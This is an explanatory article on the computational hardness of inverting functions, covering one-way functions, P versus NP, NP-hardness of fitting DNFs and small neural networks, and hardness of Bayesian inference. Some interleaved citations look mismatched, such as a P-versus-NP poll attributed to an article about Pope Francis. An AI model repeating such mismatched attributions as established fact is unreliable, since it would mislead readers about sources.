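# Computational complexity of inverting functions: why learning and inference can be intractable even when evaluation is easy

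## Computing a function forward and working it backward

Inverting a function means finding an input that produces a given output. Some functions are quick to compute but seem slow to invert. Multiplication is the usual example. Computing 97 × 89 = 8633 takes one multiplication, but recovering 97 and 89 from 8633 takes a search. Someone who tries dividing 8633 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, will succeed on the twenty-fourth attempt, at 89.

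The gap between multiplying and factoring widens quickly as the numbers grow. Multiplying two 1,024-bit primes (about 308 decimal digits each) by the schoolbook method takes roughly a million one-bit multiplications, which a laptop can do almost instantly. Factoring the product by trial division would mean testing more than 10^305 primes. Far better methods exist, but every published method for ordinary computers takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would factor quickly on a large enough quantum computer.

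Published work may not include everything known about factoring. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no scheme, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses involve factoring. Two days earlier, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

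The same asymmetry appears outside arithmetic. Inferring hidden causes from observations and learning a rule from examples are both inversion problems, and both can be computationally infeasible even when only one answer fits the data.

### Efficient computation, P and NP

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input length, such as n² or n³ for an n-bit input. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2^n is about 10^30. The definition is coarse, since an algorithm that takes n^100 steps counts as efficient even though nobody could run it. Theorists keep the definition because it barely depends on the details of the machine, and because an efficient algorithm that calls another efficient algorithm as a subroutine is still efficient.

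P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For the question "Does 8633 have a factor between 2 and 90?", the certificate is 89, which one division checks. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP problem asks whether the two classes are the same. Loosely, it asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. *Pope Francis Saw the ‘Gates of Hell’* (Croucher, 2026) cites a 2019 poll in which 88% of respondents bet that the answer is no. The problem is still open, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called a solution "far out of reach for man or machine" in *VP ≠ VNP*, a November 24, 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity.

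Inverting a function means finding an input, and a program that only answers yes-or-no questions can be enough to do this. Reductions make this precise. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a proof that an efficient solver for B would give an efficient solver for A. For example, finding factors reduces to answering questions of the form "does N have a factor between 2 and k?" The smallest prime factor of 8633 is at most 92, because 93² is 8649. The answer is "no" for the range 2 to 46 and "no" again for 2 to 69. Each answer halves the remaining range, so at most seven questions are needed to find the factor 89. For the product of two 1,024-bit primes, about a thousand questions are enough.

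Reductions can also show that a problem is hard, because if A reduces to B and A is hard, then B must be hard. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. An efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem would prove that P = NP. Most hardness results about learning and inference are proved by reductions from problems assumed to be hard, and we can be only as confident in each result as we are in that assumption.

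### Hard on some inputs, hard on most

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. It is hard on average, for a given probability distribution, if efficient algorithms fail on inputs drawn at random from that distribution. Whether factoring is hard on average depends on how the numbers are chosen. The product of two random whole numbers is even three times out of four, and an even product can be factored immediately as 2 times half the product, so anyone who wants hard factoring problems has to choose large primes deliberately.

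A problem can be as hard as anything in NP in the worst case and trivial on average. A Boolean circuit C is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, here with one output bit. The function that maps C and an input x to C and the bit C(x) can be computed by running the circuit once. Inverting this function when the bit is 1 requires finding an input that makes the circuit output 1, which is the circuit satisfiability problem and is NP-hard.

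Now suppose that someone picks x at random, computes the bit, and hands over the circuit and the bit. The inverter can guess random inputs until one gives the same bit. If a share p of all inputs gives 1, then the bit is 1 with probability p, which takes 1/p guesses on average to match, and 0 with probability 1 − p, which takes 1/(1 − p) guesses on average. Weighting each average by its probability gives a total of two guesses for any circuit that can output both bits. A circuit that always gives the same bit takes one guess. The circuits that make satisfiability hard are those where almost no input gives 1, so a random x almost never produces a 1.

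### One-way functions

Cryptography needs functions that are hard to invert on average, and its central definition makes this precise. In the version that MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), a set of course slides, presents, a function f from bit strings to bit strings is one-way if it meets two conditions:

- Some polynomial-time algorithm computes f(x) for every x.
- For every polynomial-time algorithm A that may flip coins, and for all sufficiently large n, Pr[A(f(x)) = x′ with f(x′) = f(x)] < negl(n), where the probability is over a uniformly random n-bit x and A's own coin flips.

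Here negl(n) stands for a negligible function, one that eventually drops below 1/n^c for every constant c.

The condition on A covers every efficient algorithm, including undiscovered ones, so decades of failed attempts at factoring are evidence, but not proof, that multiplying large primes is one-way. A succeeds if it finds any x′ that f maps to the right output, even if x′ is not the x originally used.

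The probability makes this an average-case definition. The average is over random inputs x, so outputs f(x) with many preimages come up more often than outputs with few. A can succeed with probability at least 2^−n by guessing, so no definition could require a success rate of zero. The definition is still very strict because attackers can try many targets. An algorithm that inverts one output in n³ would be expected to break one of n³ independent targets, and n³ attempts still fit in polynomial time. Cryptographers also study weakly one-way functions, where efficient algorithms need only fail on a noticeable share of inputs. Any weakly one-way function can be turned into a one-way function by applying it to many independent inputs at once, so that an attacker has to invert every copy.

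Because the definition applies only to "sufficiently large n", it describes what happens as n grows and doesn't determine how hard the problem is at any particular length. The number 8633 is easy to factor even if factoring is hard in general, and an engineer choosing a key length has to look at the best known attacks. Textbook versions also give A the length n. Otherwise, a function that shrinks its input enormously could count as hard merely because A's time limit depends on the length of what it reads, which would leave it no time to write out an answer.

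A function is one-way because finding an input that produces a given output is computationally hard, not because the function destroys information. The function that maps every n-bit string to a string of n zeros destroys all information about its input, yet it is trivial to invert, since any n-bit string is a correct answer. Addition loses some information. We cannot tell from the sum 97 + 89 = 186 which two numbers were added, but 100 and 86 are a correct answer. Multiplying two primes loses only their order, because 97 × 89 = 8633 has no other factorization into primes, yet multiplication is the operation that seems hard to undo. Some candidate one-way functions are even one-to-one on strings of each length, so every output determines its input completely.

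### One-way functions and P versus NP

If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, every function computable in polynomial time is easy to invert. Given such a function f and its output y on some n-bit input, an algorithm can find an n-bit x with f(x) = y one bit at a time. It first checks whether any n-bit x that begins with 0 satisfies f(x) = y. This problem is in NP, because x is a certificate that can be checked by evaluating f once, so if P = NP it can be decided in polynomial time. If such an x exists, the algorithm fixes the first bit as 0, and otherwise as 1. It then finds each remaining bit in the same way, keeping the bits already fixed, and has all of x after n checks.

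Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist. P ≠ NP would mean only that some problems in NP have hard inputs, and those inputs could be so rare, or so difficult to find, that no one ever encountered them. Even a problem that was hard on average might not yield a one-way function, because there might be no efficient way to generate hard instances together with their solutions. A one-way function makes this possible, since anyone can pick x, compute f(x), and have a hard puzzle whose solution, x, they already know.

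Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan proved in 2003 that no reduction that fixes all its queries in advance can derive average-case hardness from the worst-case hardness of NP-complete problems, unless a widely believed separation between complexity classes is false.

The existence of one-way functions would imply P ≠ NP, but neither has been proved. Leonid Levin described an explicit function that is one-way if any function is. Roughly, it treats part of its input as a program and runs that program for a limited time on the rest, so inverting it would mean inverting every efficient function.

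### Inference runs a simulator backward

A simulator is a function from hidden causes to observations. A medical simulator, for example, might take a patient's diseases and return symptoms. If the simulator uses random numbers, they can count as another input. Inference inverts this function by starting from the observations and finding which causes could have produced them.

Statisticians usually want more than one possible cause. They want the posterior, the probability distribution of the hidden variables z given the observation x. Bayes' rule provides a formula for it:

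P(z | x) = P(x | z) P(z) / Σ P(x | z′) P(z′)

The numerator in Bayes' rule is often easy to compute because it involves only one setting of the causes, while the denominator is a sum over every setting. With 40 diseases, each present or absent, the sum has about 1.1 trillion terms, and with 300 it has more terms than there are atoms in the observable universe. Adding up that many terms one by one is impractical, so a formula for the posterior doesn't necessarily provide a practical way to compute it. A long sum doesn't prove that the problem is hard, however, since many models have a structure that allows shortcuts.

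Uncertainty about causes is separate from the difficulty of computing them, as two toy simulators illustrate. The first picks two whole numbers between 1 and 100 at random and reports their sum. If the sum is 186, the posterior is uniform over fifteen ordered pairs, from (86, 100) to (100, 86), so a good deal of uncertainty remains, but the posterior is easy to write down. The second picks two random primes and reports their product. If the product is 8633, the posterior puts probability one half on each of (97, 89) and (89, 97), so only the order is uncertain. With 1,024-bit primes, the order is still the only uncertainty, but computing the posterior is hard because it requires factoring the product.

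When a simulator is deterministic, every sample from the posterior is an input that produces the observation, so a fast posterior sampler would also be a fast inverter. If the simulator is a one-way function and the hidden cause is a uniformly random string, then by definition every efficient inference algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding even one cause that fits the observation. A fast inverter does not automatically give a posterior sampler, because it may return the same cause every time when many causes fit.

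### Learning recovers a rule from its labels

In learning, the function to be inverted takes a rule f and returns its labels f(x₁), …, f(x_m) on fixed inputs x₁, …, x_m. Computing the labels only requires applying the rule m times. A learner is given the inputs and labels and must find the rule, or a predictor that does as well on new inputs.

Without some restriction on the rule, labelled examples cannot help a learner predict the labels of unseen inputs, however much computing time it has. In an example from MIT, the inputs are four bits long, so there are 16 inputs and 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules. After seven labelled examples, 2^9 = 512 rules still fit, and on each of the nine unseen inputs exactly half of them give the label 1.

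Inversion becomes easy if the learner knows that the rule is a conjunction, an AND of some of the bits or their negations. There are 3^4 = 81 such rules, since each of the four bits can appear plain, appear negated or be left out. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes a fast way to find one that fits. The method starts with the AND of all eight possible terms and, for every example with label 1, removes the terms that are false on it. Two of MIT's seven examples have label 1, the inputs 0011 and 1001. The input 0011 leaves "not x₁", "not x₂", "x₃" and "x₄", and 1001 then removes "not x₁" and "x₃". The resulting rule, "x₄ and not x₂", also gives the right label on the five examples with label 0, and it is the only one of the 81 conjunctions that fits all seven. The method takes polynomial time for inputs of any length.

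The standard definition of successful learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Let C be a class of rules that label n-bit inputs with 0 or 1. The target f can be any rule in C, and the inputs can follow any probability distribution D. The learner knows neither f nor D. It receives two numbers, ε and δ, and independent examples (x, f(x)), with x drawn from D. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a predictor h whose error, the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x) on a fresh x from D, is at most ε. Learning is efficient if the running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target rule.

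The learner must be allowed a small error ε because some inputs may be too rare to appear in a sample of reasonable size, and a small probability of failure δ because the sample may be unrepresentative. But it must handle every target in C and every distribution, so a class is not efficiently PAC learnable if every efficient algorithm fails on at least one combination of target and distribution.

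A proper learner must output a rule from C itself, while an improper learner may output any predictor that is quick to evaluate. MIT calls these two versions of the problem representation dependent and representation independent. The improper learner's extra freedom can matter because the same function often has several forms. For example, "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" agrees on every input with "(x₁ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₄) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₄)". Servedio describes a learner for ORs of k conjunctions that always outputs an AND of ORs and runs in time n^O(k), which is polynomial for any fixed k. The predictor must be quick to evaluate because otherwise a learner could return its raw examples with an instruction to search for a matching rule whenever somebody wants a prediction.

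An inverter finds a rule in C that fits the labels, and with enough examples such a rule predicts well, so inversion is sufficient for learning. It may not be necessary when learning is improper, because a predictor outside C may be easy to find even if finding a matching rule in C is hard. Proving that improper learning is hard therefore takes a stronger argument that rules out every efficient predictor.

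### Enough data, too much search

How many examples are enough? For a finite class H of candidate rules that includes the target, there is a simple bound, which Servedio presents in a slightly more general form. With

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random examples, any rule in H that fits all of them has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof takes a few lines. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule gives the right label on one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H| e^(−εm). The value of m above makes this equal to δ.

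Consider a class of 2^128 rules, one for each 128-bit string, with a target error of 0.1 and failure probability of 0.01. The natural logarithm of 2^128 is about 88.7 and that of 100 is about 4.6, so the bound gives 93.3 / 0.1, or 934 examples after rounding up. But a learner that tries every rule must check about 3.4 × 10^38 of them, which would take some 11 trillion years at 10^18 rules a second. Moving to 256-bit strings slightly less than doubles the number of examples, to 1,821, but squares the number of rules to try.

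The number of examples sufficient for learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, which is about the length of the description needed to pick one out. As Servedio points out, a polynomial number of examples is therefore enough to learn even the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, if the learner has unlimited time. Classes like these don't require too much data, but finding a rule that fits the data may still be hard.

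Finding a rule that fits the examples may also be easy, because a search need not try every rule. A parity rule labels a string by whether the number of ones in a chosen subset of its bits is odd or even, so there are 2^128 such rules for 128-bit strings. Each example gives one linear equation about the subset, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds a parity that fits all 934 examples in roughly 15 million bit operations. Pseudorandom functions use a secret key and are meant to be indistinguishable from random functions. A family of them with a 128-bit key also has 2^128 rules, and 934 examples are again enough to determine a good predictor, but nobody has published a comparable shortcut for the best candidates.

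## Proofs that fitting a model to data is NP-hard

Gaussian elimination finds a parity that fits the data without trying every parity. To show that a class of rules has no such shortcut unless P = NP, theorists usually reduce a known NP-hard problem, such as graph colouring, to the problem of fitting a rule from that class. The reduction is a fast procedure that turns every instance of the NP-hard problem into a training set that some rule in the class fits if and only if the instance has a solution.

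### Colouring a graph by fitting a rule

Pitt and Valiant's *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) gives a reduction of this kind for 3-term DNFs, which are ORs of three conjunctions, called terms. The proof covers any fixed number of terms greater than one and starts from a generalization of graph colouring. Lecture notes by Juba and Lu (2015) give a simpler version for three terms. It starts from 3-colouring, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether we can colour a graph's vertices with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

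The training set has one input bit for each vertex. Each vertex gives an example with label 1, which has a 0 at that vertex and 1s everywhere else. Each edge gives an example with label 0, which has 0s at its two ends and 1s everywhere else. For a graph with four vertices and the edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, the examples are:

| Source | Inputs x₁x₂x₃x₄ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertices 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | 1 |
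| Edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 | 0011, 0101, 1001, 1100 | 0 |

A colouring gives a rule that fits the examples. The rule is an OR of one term per colour, and each term is the AND of the bits whose vertices do not have that colour. If vertices 1 and 4 are red, vertex 2 is green and vertex 3 is blue, the rule is "(x₂ and x₃) or (x₁ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₁ and x₂ and x₄)". Vertex 1's example, 0111, makes the red term true because that term leaves out x₁. The example for edge 1–2, 0011, makes every term false because no term leaves out both x₁ and x₂.

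Conversely, any 3-term DNF that fits gives a colouring. We treat the three terms as colours and give each vertex a term that is true on its example. Suppose an edge joins vertices i and j, and both received the same term. The term is true on i's example, where xᵢ is 0, and on j's example, where xᵢ is 1, so it cannot depend on xᵢ. The edge's example differs from j's example only in xᵢ, so the term is true there too, and the rule labels the edge's example 1 instead of 0. A rule that fits can't do this, so the colouring is valid. If we add the edges 1–4 and 2–4, every pair of vertices is joined, so the graph needs four colours and no 3-term DNF fits the ten examples.

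Pitt and Valiant extend the hardness result from fitting to PAC learning by choosing the distribution of examples. Suppose each of the eight examples in the table has probability 1/8, and a proper learner must achieve an error of at most 0.1. A single mistake would give an error of 0.125, so the learner has to fit all eight. Since a PAC learner may occasionally fail, this yields a randomized algorithm for 3-colouring that sometimes misses a colouring but never reports a false one. The class RP contains the yes-or-no questions that polynomial-time algorithms with this one-sided error can answer. Therefore, no efficient proper learner for 3-term DNFs exists if RP ≠ NP, an unproved assumption that implies P ≠ NP.

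Pitt and Valiant showed that a target with k terms, where k is at least 4, stays hard to learn even if the learner may use 2k − 3 terms.

### The same rules in another form

The problem becomes easy if the learner may output a 3-CNF, which is an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three bits or their negations. Servedio's improper learner for ORs of conjunctions uses this approach, which works because every 3-term DNF is equivalent to a 3-CNF. The equivalent 3-CNF contains every clause made of one item from each term, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 clauses for the rule above. If some term is true, all its items are true, so every clause contains a true item and is true. If all three terms are false, each contains a false item, and the clause made of those three items is false.

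An n-bit input has at most (2n)³ possible clauses. The learner computes the value of each clause on each example and treats these values as new input bits. A 3-CNF is then a conjunction of the new bits, and the elimination method for conjunctions takes polynomial time to find one that fits the examples.

This learner doesn't solve 3-colouring, because every graph's training set has a 3-CNF that fits it, whether or not the graph is 3-colourable. The AND of the clauses "xᵢ or xⱼ", one for each edge, always fits. An edge's example makes its own clause false, while a vertex's example contains only one 0 and so makes every clause true. The NP-hardness came from requiring a formula with three terms.

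Pitt and Valiant proved that rules such as "it is an elephant if it has at least 5 of these 12 features" are also hard to learn properly if RP ≠ NP, but a learner that may give the features unequal weights can learn them efficiently.

Learning with 3-CNFs, the richer form, requires more data, at least according to the sample bound given earlier. For 100-bit inputs, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01, the bound is about 3,300 examples for 3-term DNFs and about 9.2 million for 3-CNFs.

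### Small neural networks

A threshold node in a neural network outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a network in which two such nodes each receive all n binary inputs and a third combines their outputs. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit all the examples is NP-complete, even though the network stays at three nodes as n grows and the number of examples grows in proportion to n.

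Their reduction starts from set splitting, which asks whether we can divide a set into two parts so that no listed subset lies entirely in one part. For example, the set might have elements s₁, s₂ and s₃, with the listed subsets {s₁, s₂} and {s₂, s₃}. The inputs 100, 010 and 001 represent the elements and get the label 0. The inputs 110 and 011 represent the subsets and get the label 1, as does the input 000.

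If the third node computes AND, then for each element, at least one of the first two nodes must reject its input, and we put the element in the part belonging to a node that does. Both nodes must accept 000 and 110. A node that accepts 000 but rejects both 100 and 010 would also reject 110, so s₁ and s₂ go into different parts, as the subset {s₁, s₂} requires. Six more examples on three additional inputs rule out every other way of using the third node.

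As with DNFs, changing the representation can make fitting easier. Blum and Rivest also proved hardness for a version of their network whose third node computes XOR, if inputs may take three values. Yet a single threshold node that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any data that this network fits, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. In *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions* (1995), DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag later proved a similar hardness result for a three-node network with a continuous activation function.

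Modern networks often use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, w·x + b) for an input vector x, weights w and a bias b. The simplest ReLU network adds and subtracts the outputs of k ReLUs. Whether training it is hard depends on which of k and the dimension of x are constant. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that training is NP-hard when k is constant and x can have any dimension. Froese and Hertrich (2023) proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that it is also NP-hard when x has two dimensions and k can be any number.

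| Constant | Free to grow | Difficulty of training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU | Inputs, examples | Polynomial time if an exact fit exists; otherwise, minimizing the squared error is NP-hard | Goel and colleagues |
| k ReLUs, for any k ≥ 2 | Inputs, examples | NP-hard even if an exact fit exists | Goel and colleagues |
| Two inputs | ReLUs, examples | NP-hard to decide whether an exact fit exists | Froese and Hertrich |
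| Both ReLUs and inputs | Examples | Polynomial time | Arora and colleagues (2018), as reported by Froese and Hertrich |

Froese and Hertrich show that fitting a ReLU network to data is NP-hard even when the network has only two inputs. They place data points in the plane so that any group of four ReLUs that fits them must form a straight ridge, which can run in only a few directions. Each direction stands for one option in a logic puzzle, and additional points where ridges cross enforce the puzzle's constraints.

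The polynomial-time result in the last row has limited practical use because the algorithm's running time on m examples with d inputs and k ReLUs includes a factor of m^(dk). With five ReLUs, ten inputs and 1,000 examples, that factor is 10^150.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, showed that training deep ReLU networks remains NP-complete when the weights have a limited number of bits, as they do on real computers. With arbitrary real weights, training belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe are even harder.

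### From worst cases to ordinary training

People train networks far larger than these every day. *Representation Independent Hardness of Learning* (Sharan and Mukherjee, 2021) calls it a "major challenge" to reconcile that success with worst-case hardness. Part of the explanation is that the hard training sets are contrived. A reduction needs only some inputs that encode a colouring or a logic puzzle, and gives no reason to expect photographs or text to have that structure. Pitt and Valiant noted that their proofs establish hardness only for particular distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against reading the three-node theorem as a proof that small networks are impossible to train in practice.

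The theorems also concern perfect fits, while users often need only an approximate one. Accepting an approximate fit makes the problem easier only in some cases. When it is NP-hard to find a fit with zero error, it is also NP-hard to come within a factor of 100 of the smallest error, because 100 times zero is still zero. Blum and Rivest report that J. Stephen Judd had already shown that, for some irregular networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights fit even two-thirds of the examples.

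Allowing a fixed amount of additional error helps more. If the inputs, weights and labels are bounded, an algorithm from Goel and colleagues comes within ε of the smallest average squared error in time 2^O(k⁵/ε²) multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of inputs and examples, which is polynomial for any constant k and ε. When an exact fit exists, the exponent falls to roughly k³/ε. They also argued that the dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable in that case, assuming a strengthened form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The ETH held that 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some input makes a 3-CNF true, takes time exponential in the number n of variables. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the ETH and therefore its strengthened form.

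Another reply is that practitioners can use overparameterized networks, which are much larger than the data require. If a network has at least as many ReLUs as there are examples, and no input appears with two different labels, an exact fit always exists and is easy to construct. One can sort the inputs along a direction in which they all have different positions, and give each input its own ReLU, which is zero on all earlier inputs and positive from that input onwards. Scaling the ReLUs in order then lets each one correct the output at its own input without changing the earlier outputs. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, Dey and Lan, 2018) gives a polynomial-time training algorithm for networks with one ReLU per example, but also proves that training a network of two ReLUs feeding a third is NP-hard.

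Less extreme enlargement can be enough. In *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) showed how to replace any constant-size ReLU network design with another of the same depth that can represent at least as many functions and can be trained optimally in polynomial time. The new design's size depends only on the old one's, not on the amount of data.

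Overparameterization is a good answer to these NP-hardness proofs, just as 3-CNFs are to Pitt and Valiant's. These proofs all concern networks of a prescribed size, and a user who wants predictions has no reason to insist on that size. A wide network makes fitting easy, but whether it predicts new examples well depends on the function and the training method. The construction with one ReLU per example would fit random labels just as easily. It would also fit 934 examples of a pseudorandom function, and then do no better than guessing on new inputs if the function really is pseudorandom.

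### Trading examples for time

The 3-CNF learner gains speed by using a richer class, for which the general bound calls for more examples. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, proved that for some classes a fast learner must use more examples than a slow one, whatever form its predictor takes. They constructed a class of rules with three properties:

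- A learner with exponential time, 2^O(n), needs only O(1/ε) examples, however large n is.
- With O(n/ε) examples, a learner needs only O(n/ε) time.
- If RP ≠ NP, no polynomial-time learner succeeds with O(log n) examples once ε is below a certain constant.

Each rule in the class is defined by one logical formula φ. If φ has a solution, the rule uses the first one in alphabetical order, encoded with an error-correcting code so that the solution can be recovered even if a small fraction of the encoded bits are wrong. The rule takes a formula and a position i as input. The label is bit i of the encoded solution if the input formula is φ, and 0 otherwise. If φ has no solution, the label is always 0.

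A single example with label 1 reveals φ, so a slow learner can solve φ by brute force to learn the whole rule. A fast learner can instead collect O(n/ε) examples and memorize the inputs with label 1.

A fast learner can't work from very few examples, because we could use such a learner to solve φ. Suppose φ has 1,000 variables and the learner needs only 20 examples. We pick 20 random positions in the encoded solution. We don't know their labels, but there are only 2^20, or about a million, possibilities, so we can run the learner on each of them. Each time, we use the resulting predictor to predict every bit of the encoded solution, correct the errors, and check whether the result satisfies φ. If φ has a solution, one of the guesses gives the true labels, and on that run the learner will probably produce a predictor accurate enough for the code to recover the solution. Because we check every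 candidate, a wrong guess can't make us accept a false solution. With O(log n) examples, the number of guesses is polynomial in n, so this procedure would be an efficient randomized algorithm for an NP-complete problem.

The argument uses only the predictor's labels, so it also covers improper learners. In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao identified an obstacle to basing the hardness of improper learning on NP-hardness. This argument avoids that obstacle because it applies only to learners that use few examples. With 1,000 examples, the reduction would have to try 2^1000 guesses, which would make it useless.

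Blanc and colleagues also proved a sharper version, assuming a randomized form of the ETH, in which a learner with δn examples, for some constant δ > 0, needs more than 2^(δn) time. That assumption has also been refuted. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) still consider it plausible that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any constant c < 1, which is a weaker hypothesis. If it also holds for randomized algorithms, the same proof shows that n^0.99 examples are too few for any polynomial-time learner. Even then, the class is hard to learn only when examples are scarce, since a learner with O(n/ε) examples can simply memorize.

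## Proofs that inference is hard when simulation is easy

Unlike a learner, who has to find an unknown rule, someone doing inference already has the whole simulator. Working backward from an observation to its causes can still be infeasible. Theorists have proved hardness results both for the networks of causes and effects that statisticians draw by hand and for the neural networks that generate images.

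### Writing a formula as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a simulator in the form of a diagram. Each node is a random variable, and arrows run to it from its parents, the variables that influence it directly. The arrows never form a loop. Each node also has a table with the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete setting is the product of one entry from each table:

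P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Drawing a sample takes one pass through the network. We visit parents before their children and draw each node's value from the row of its table that matches its parents' values.

A network can also encode a 3SAT formula, such as

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (a or not b or not c)

The nodes a, b and c are fair coin flips. Each clause has a node with a, b and c as parents, and its table gives "true" probability 1 on the rows where the clause holds and 0 on the other row. Another node computes the AND of the first two clauses, and a final node computes the AND of that result and the third clause. Joining the clauses two at a time keeps the tables small, because a single AND node for m clauses would need a table with 2^m rows.

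Simulating this network means flipping three coins and evaluating the formula. The three clauses each fail on one of the eight settings (000, 110 and 011), so the last node is true with probability 5/8. If we add the other five possible clauses, every setting fails a clause and the probability drops to 0. For a formula with n variables and s satisfying settings, the probability is s/2^n, which is positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

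Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is essentially because the networks can encode Boolean formulas. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm computes exact probabilities in every network.

Multiplying the exact probability by 2^n gives the number of satisfying settings, not just whether one exists. The algorithms that refuted the ETH can also compute this count. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's version takes time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and clauses. Exact inference in networks built from 3SAT formulas is therefore faster than anyone expected, but it still isn't polynomial, so the result doesn't contradict Cooper's theorem.

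### Approximate probabilities

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that computing an approximate probability, which most users would accept, is also NP-hard for two kinds of approximation. Their theorem rules out even randomized polynomial-time algorithms if RP ≠ NP.

A relative approximation is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true probability. It is zero only when the true probability is zero, so computing it is enough to decide whether a formula is satisfiable.

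An absolute approximation must come within ε of the true probability. This is easy without observations. We run the simulator 10,000 times and count how often the event happens, and the estimate is usually off by about 0.01 or less. But suppose we observe that every clause is true and want the probability that a is true. In the example it is 3/5, since a is true in three of the five satisfying settings. The textbook section *Probabilistic Inference* states that approximating a probability given observations is hard for any ε below 0.5. An error of at most 0.5 is possible with no information, by always answering 0.5.

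Even such a crude estimate is enough to solve 3SAT. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability is above 0, so some satisfying setting sets *a* to true, and we fix *a* as true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the true probability is below 1, so we can fix *a* as false. We then fix the other variables in the same way and check the complete setting against the formula.

Inference can be intractable even for formulas that are easy to satisfy, as Roth (1993) showed in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*. A monotone formula, such as "(a or b) and (b or c)", contains no negations, so making every variable true satisfies it. Roth proved that counting the satisfying settings is intractable even for monotone formulas with very short clauses and variables that each occur only a few times. For most of the restricted classes that Roth studied, approximate counting is intractable too. We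 can therefore know that a probability is positive and still have no feasible way to estimate it within a reasonable factor.

These proofs depend on probability tables that contain zeros and ones. Huggins describes a later algorithm, by Dagum and Luby (1997), that gives relative approximations in polynomial time if changing the values of a node's parents changes the probability of each of the node's values by at most a polynomial factor. A clause node violates this condition because its probability of being true jumps from 0 to 1. The algorithm suits problems with only a few observations. With many observations, inference becomes hard again, because a hundred independent reports that a clause is true, each 90% reliable, amount to near certainty.

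### Networks with low treewidth

The shape of a network can make exact inference easy. In a chain x₁ → x₂ → … → x₃₀₀ of yes-or-no variables, the probability that x₃₀₀ is true is a sum over 2^299 settings of the other variables. But x₁ directly affects only x₂, so we can sum over x₁ first and store two results, one for each value of x₂. We then sum over x₂, and so on down the chain. Each step takes four multiplications, for a total of about 1,200.

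Treewidth measures how large these intermediate tables have to be. To define it, we link all parents that share a child, replace the arrows with plain links, and group the variables into overlapping bags arranged in a tree. Any two linked variables must share a bag, and the bags containing a given variable must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest bag minus one, using the grouping that makes this number smallest. A chain has treewidth 1, because bags of two neighbouring variables are enough.

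The standard exact method, the junction-tree algorithm, passes tables between neighbouring bags. With yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, no table needs more than 2^(w+1) entries. The running time is therefore linear in the size of the network and exponential only in its treewidth, as Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag note in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Engineers therefore limit how many parents each variable has. In a hard 3SAT formula, the clauses tie the variables together so tightly that every grouping has a large bag.

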